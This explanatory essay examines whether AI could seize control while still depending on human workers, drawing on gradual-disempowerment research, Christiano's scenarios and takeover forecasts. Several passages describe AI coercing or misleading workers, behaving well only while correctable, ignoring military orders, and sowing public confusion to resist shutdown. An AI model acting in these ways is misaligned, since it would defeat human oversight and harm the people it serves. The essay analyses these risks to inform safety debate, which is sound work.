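According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because only real use reveals what needs fixing. The commentary offers the possible reply that an AI trained to be a superhuman programmer may develop general skills, such as planning and keeping track of a long project, that let it learn other work with much less feedback.

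Binder goes further and argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. The argument is plausible, but "every remote job" is a very demanding condition. The best model on the Remote Labor Index completes 41% of freelance projects, and proving theorems uses few of the skills a robot needs. Training methods have carried over to robotics better than skills have, since robots now learn from large amounts of data, much as language models do.

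Physical work is also difficult because each attempt takes time and can break something. In a factory, it is often easy to tell whether a job went well, because the part fits or the chip works. Open-ended office work is difficult for a different reason. An AI can easily write a research paper, for example, but the paper is hard to grade.

A large fleet of robots could partly solve this. If 10,000 robots each attempted a task every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, they would make about 29 million attempts a day. Learning this way is practical when a failure means a dropped box, but much less so when it ruins a wafer worth $20,000, and nobody would let an AI cause blackouts while learning to run a transmission grid. Trial and error is therefore likely to bring AI into warehouses and simple assembly well before it helps much in chip factories. To run grids, AI will have to rely on simulation and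 what it has learned elsewhere.

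## Could people lose control while AI still depends on them?

AI may need people for decades to dig ore, mend power lines and service chip factories, but that wouldn't necessarily keep people in charge. An AI could hire the workers it needed, mislead them, or act through a government that ordered them to work. People might also give up control gradually, without any AI trying to take it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely either outcome is, and nobody has measured how many people AI depends on now.

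### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people. In Cotra and Lee, she says a takeover with the help of coerced or willing people becomes a serious concern once that number falls to thousands or hundreds.

The more workers an AI secretly coerces, the more likely it is that at least one will raise the alarm. Suppose each worker has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. With 500 workers, there is about a 61% chance that nobody does. With 10,000 workers, the chance is about one in 22,000.

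Lee is sure that thousands of human workers wouldn't be enough, though he doesn't know whether AI would need millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work while a few thousand people do the rest, as in today's most automated factories. Lee replies that the remaining jobs are too scattered for that, because somebody has to cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them.

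Lee's argument is strongest for jobs that can't wait. If a mine needed people for only two days a month, one travelling crew could look after ten mines. Lee is also thinking of a modern civilisation with all its products, whereas an AI whose only goal was survival could do without most of them. It would still need many people, though, as long as things broke in thousands of places at once.

Cotra wants a mapping study that would record what people and robots each do at TSMC, at power stations and at every other stage. It would work out how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs, and how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

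Researchers would first have to decide whom to count. The International Energy Agency estimates that roughly 70 million people work in energy worldwide. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so a proportional share of those workers would be about a million people. An AI could keep 1.5% of the world's power stations and abandon the rest, but it couldn't scale down every supplier this way. ASML, for example, is the only maker of EUV machines. The workers also need food, housing and doctors, and including the people who provide those could make the total several times larger.

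### AI as the expert, people as the hands

Cotra and Lee both expect that AI could sustain itself by directing people through cameras and earpieces before it could do without human labor. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because if 1,000 bodies were enough, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. He hopes people wouldn't accept this.

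Companies might use AI to direct human workers for ordinary commercial reasons. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise output about tenfold. Kokotajlo also considers it a possible step towards a robot economy. In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he discussed superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

The AI in this arrangement would depend completely on human labour, but each worker would have less power than a skilled worker has today. Samsung's engineers can disrupt a chip factory by staying at home because few other people know how to do their jobs. If the AI had that knowledge, it could replace a striker with almost anyone physically able to do the work. The workers could still stop everything by all refusing to work, but they would have to organise while wearing equipment that let the AI hear them.

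Qatar shows how little control an indispensable workforce can have. Migrants make up more than 90% of its workers, and the economy would stop within days without them, but they can't vote and have very little freedom to strike. The state doesn't depend on any particular worker, so it can deport those who cause trouble. In the years before the 2022 World Cup, migrants did gain a minimum wage and the right to change jobs without their employer's permission, though much of the pressure for this came from abroad.

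An AI might not need threats to keep people working for it. Power-station workers usually keep coming to work when their company is sold, as long as the new owner pays them. If an AI gained control of a utility through its managers, accounts or government, most of the staff might never have to choose whether to obey it.

People have more power when a government relies on them to use force. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup soon collapsed. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty military personnel, far fewer than the tens of millions of people whose work may sustain AI. If drones and software replaced most of these troops, a government or an AI could depend much less on human consent, even while it still needed miners and electricians.

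Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by the time AI reaches physical supremacy, and she thinks AI systems could then trivially take over the world if they tried. She places that point well after the first self-sufficient AI. But armies could automate before mines do, because governments, unlike mine owners, may pay almost any price for a weapon that works.

### Gradual disempowerment

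People could also lose control without a coup or a rebellious AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think a less obvious reason matters more, which is that institutions need people to function.

States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Countries had to educate their people to get a productive workforce, and they had a reason to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. The paper suggests that this kind of investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

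AI then removes the need for human workers. Companies adopt it because it is cheaper, works without rest and can be copied. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but have few such obligations for AI. People can speed up automation by no longer training for jobs they expect to disappear. If medical students had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop becoming radiologists, hospitals would now have a shortage that only AI could fill.

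The first economic effect is on income. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If wages disappear and nobody redistributes the profits, most people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. Managers also hand more investment and purchasing decisions to AI, because firms that check every decision fall behind.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. As an invented example, suppose people direct 90% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct the other 10%. If the human part grows by 5% a year and the AI part doubles every two years, after ten years people have 63% more to spend but direct only 31% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic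 needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

Culture could drift too. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could pass ideas to each other without people, which would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and its spread still depended on people finding it interesting, so it is only weak evidence that machines could sustain a culture of their own.

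A government that depends on taxes from AI companies loses a reason to keep its citizens productive and content. Duvenaud expects unemployed citizens to become full-time activists, because demanding a larger share of AI's output would be their only way to improve their lives. Governments that restricted citizens' freedoms might then have an advantage over governments that didn't.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising. That weakens support for laws protecting human jobs, so the company replaces more workers and has more money to spend. To stop this, voters need a responsive government, and the government needs a public that can still understand what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

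### Christiano's earlier version

Much of this idea goes back to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which argues that machine learning is better at reaching easily measured goals than at achieving what people really want. For example, police software can learn by trial and error to reduce reported crime, but suppressing complaints lowers that figure just as preventing crime does.

People fix the first failures by choosing better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to check, so they need AI to fix the failures, and that AI is also pursuing something measurable. Christiano describes investors who still own very profitable companies but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. He calls this "going out with a whimper". There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people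 really do get richer for a while.

The second half of *What failure looks like* adds a scenario in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well only while people can still correct them. In one version, nothing dramatic happens until a military leader who still has formal authority gives an order and the automated forces ignore it.

The 2019 essay is therefore mainly about AI that pursues the wrong thing. Kulveit and colleagues say more about why institutions would neglect people's interests, and their argument works even if each AI does what its owner asks. Christiano came closer to their view in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once society had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees", people couldn't take the work back, because they would have no alternative workforce and the AI workers could stop them.

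### Oil states and pensioners

Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate how much people's influence depends on their usefulness. If AI did all the work, the income that now goes to labour would go to the owners of AI and machinery. At first those owners would be people, so the immediate result would be a much more unequal society rather than one run by machines. The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households, so most people would lose a great deal unless they used their votes to get some of it back.

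Countries that live on oil provide some evidence about what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar ones. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the period since 1963, but its ruler suspended it again in 2024, for up to four years. However, many oil-rich autocracies were autocracies before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

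Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Its government has saved about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each inhabitant. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a huge source of income that needs few workers. But Norwegians still do most other jobs, pay high taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't show what would happen if the state didn't need them at all.

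The Gulf monarchies also treat their own citizens generously, which counts against the bleakest predictions. They do this partly because they fear unrest. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler with an automated police force would have less to fear from protesters, and so less reason to pay. No oil state has been in that position, because they all still need human police officers.

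Retired people are a more encouraging case. They show that votes and legal rights can protect people for decades after their employers stop needing them. Most retirees do no paid work, yet about 75% of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Social Security pays out about 5% of GDP a year, and politicians are afraid to cut it.

Retirees may keep receiving support partly because younger people are still working. Fewer than three workers pay into Social Security for each person receiving benefits, and those workers support the system because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. A government of mostly AI systems would have neither reason. But supporting people would become much cheaper. If output grew tenfold, pensions that now cost 5% of GDP would cost 0.5% at the same standard of living.

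The evidence from pensions and oil therefore supports relative disempowerment more than absolute disempowerment. It is easy to imagine people living comfortably on a tiny share of an enormous economy they no longer direct. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what the rest of the economy is used for, and on whether people could still defend their share if someone tried to take it.

### Loyal AI and organised opposition

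80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says advanced AI might solve the problem by default. If AI systems did what their users wanted, a voter could have an AI adviser as capable as any lobbyist's. It could read every bill, warn of policies that would weaken the voter's position and help negotiate agreements with millions of other people. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that represent people's interests.

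This would help, but loyal AI doesn't remove the competition between its users. If two countries each have a loyal AI adviser, both advisers may recommend automating the army because the other country might do it first. The same could happen with companies, where boards already have reasons to delegate more. The advisers could also help negotiate a treaty, and might be much better than diplomats at checking that both sides kept it. They would be most useful early on, because even a perfect adviser could do little for people who had nothing left to bargain with.

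A billionaire could also afford far more computing power than a pensioner, so the billionaire's AI adviser might be more effective even if both advisers were equally loyal. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned about people using AI to oppress others than about AI killing everyone. In that future, most people would lose control while some kept it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster and nobody organises serious opposition. But people would react to what they expected AI to do as well as to what it had already done. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of losing control could likewise start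 a political conflict long before AI was able to take control.

Dockworkers have shown that people can resist automation. The union at American east-coast ports had a ban on fully automated equipment in its 2018 contract and kept it in the contract that followed its 2024 strike. Its members saw that automation was coming and could still close the ports. Their success supports Jedlička's view that the path needn't be smooth. It is also consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' view that people's leverage comes from being needed, so workers who want such protections have to win them before automation is ready to replace them.

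Opposition to AI could change the course of events without keeping people in control. A frightened government might restrict AI, or it might race to build a stronger military AI than its rivals. Jedlička's own history of weapons includes the Manhattan Project, after which governments spent more on military science. The paper gives good reasons to expect sudden changes, but it doesn't show that most of them would leave people in control.

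Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want is also open to dispute. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions and found that average citizens had little independent influence once the preferences of the rich and of interest groups were taken into account. Other researchers have pointed out that average and rich Americans usually want the same policies, so average citizens still often get their way. But if ordinary people had little influence while the economy depended on them, their usefulness may have protected them less than the theory requires.

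The theory also depends on AI being better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. As long as the scattered jobs Lee describes remain, states will still have human workers to train, tax and keep reasonably content. Full economic disempowerment would therefore take decades if Lee is right about robots. Political influence could decline earlier, because people exercise it through work such as advising ministers, writing laws and reporting news. These are mostly desk jobs, which don't require robots.

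### Forecasts of an earlier loss of control

Some researchers think a sudden loss of control could come much sooner. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's judgements, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that when Christiano joined, he wrote of a meaningful risk of "irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

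In lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and even a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, which would reduce the risk.

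He gave shorter-term estimates a few days later in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thought the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He also thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

Christiano's three-year period ends in late 2029, more than six years before the date by which Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not, and decades before Lee's median. The forecasts are compatible because Christiano's definition concerns who makes the decisions, and AI could make them while people still do the physical work. Presidents and generals already rely on other people to mine copper and repair power stations. Similarly, an AI that could get people to follow its orders could take control without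 first replacing them.

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports how Christiano thinks this might happen. An AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was dangerous or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. Staff at data centres and power stations might keep working because nobody had given them a clear reason to stop.

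According to Franzen, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. An AI that controlled the internet would still need people to make chips, but it could have a lot of influence over them because banks, phone networks and governments depend on the internet.

Other safety researchers are much less worried. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government programme on making AI provably safe, now puts his probability of doom at 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Duvenaud's estimate is 70 to 80% by 2100. These numbers are all personal judgements. They also can't be compared as forecasts of the same event, because "doom" can include much more or much less than the takeover Christiano describes.

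Physical bottlenecks are a better argument against early extinction than against an early takeover. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that a superintelligence couldn't duplicate global supply chains overnight, because moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. Kaveh mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills everyone in 2030. Before that happens, governments give AI systems great power over the economy and the armed forces, and people help to build the robot factories. Even if the factories took another 30 years, people could have lost control near the start of that period.

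A takeover that relied on human workers might be easier to reverse, because those workers could cut the power. But they would have to agree that this was necessary, and hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries might fail along with the data centres. The more society depended on AI, the more a shutdown would hurt the people carrying it out. If an AI took control in 2029, it would still need human labour for about seven more years on Cotra's central forecast, and for nearly half a century on Lee's.
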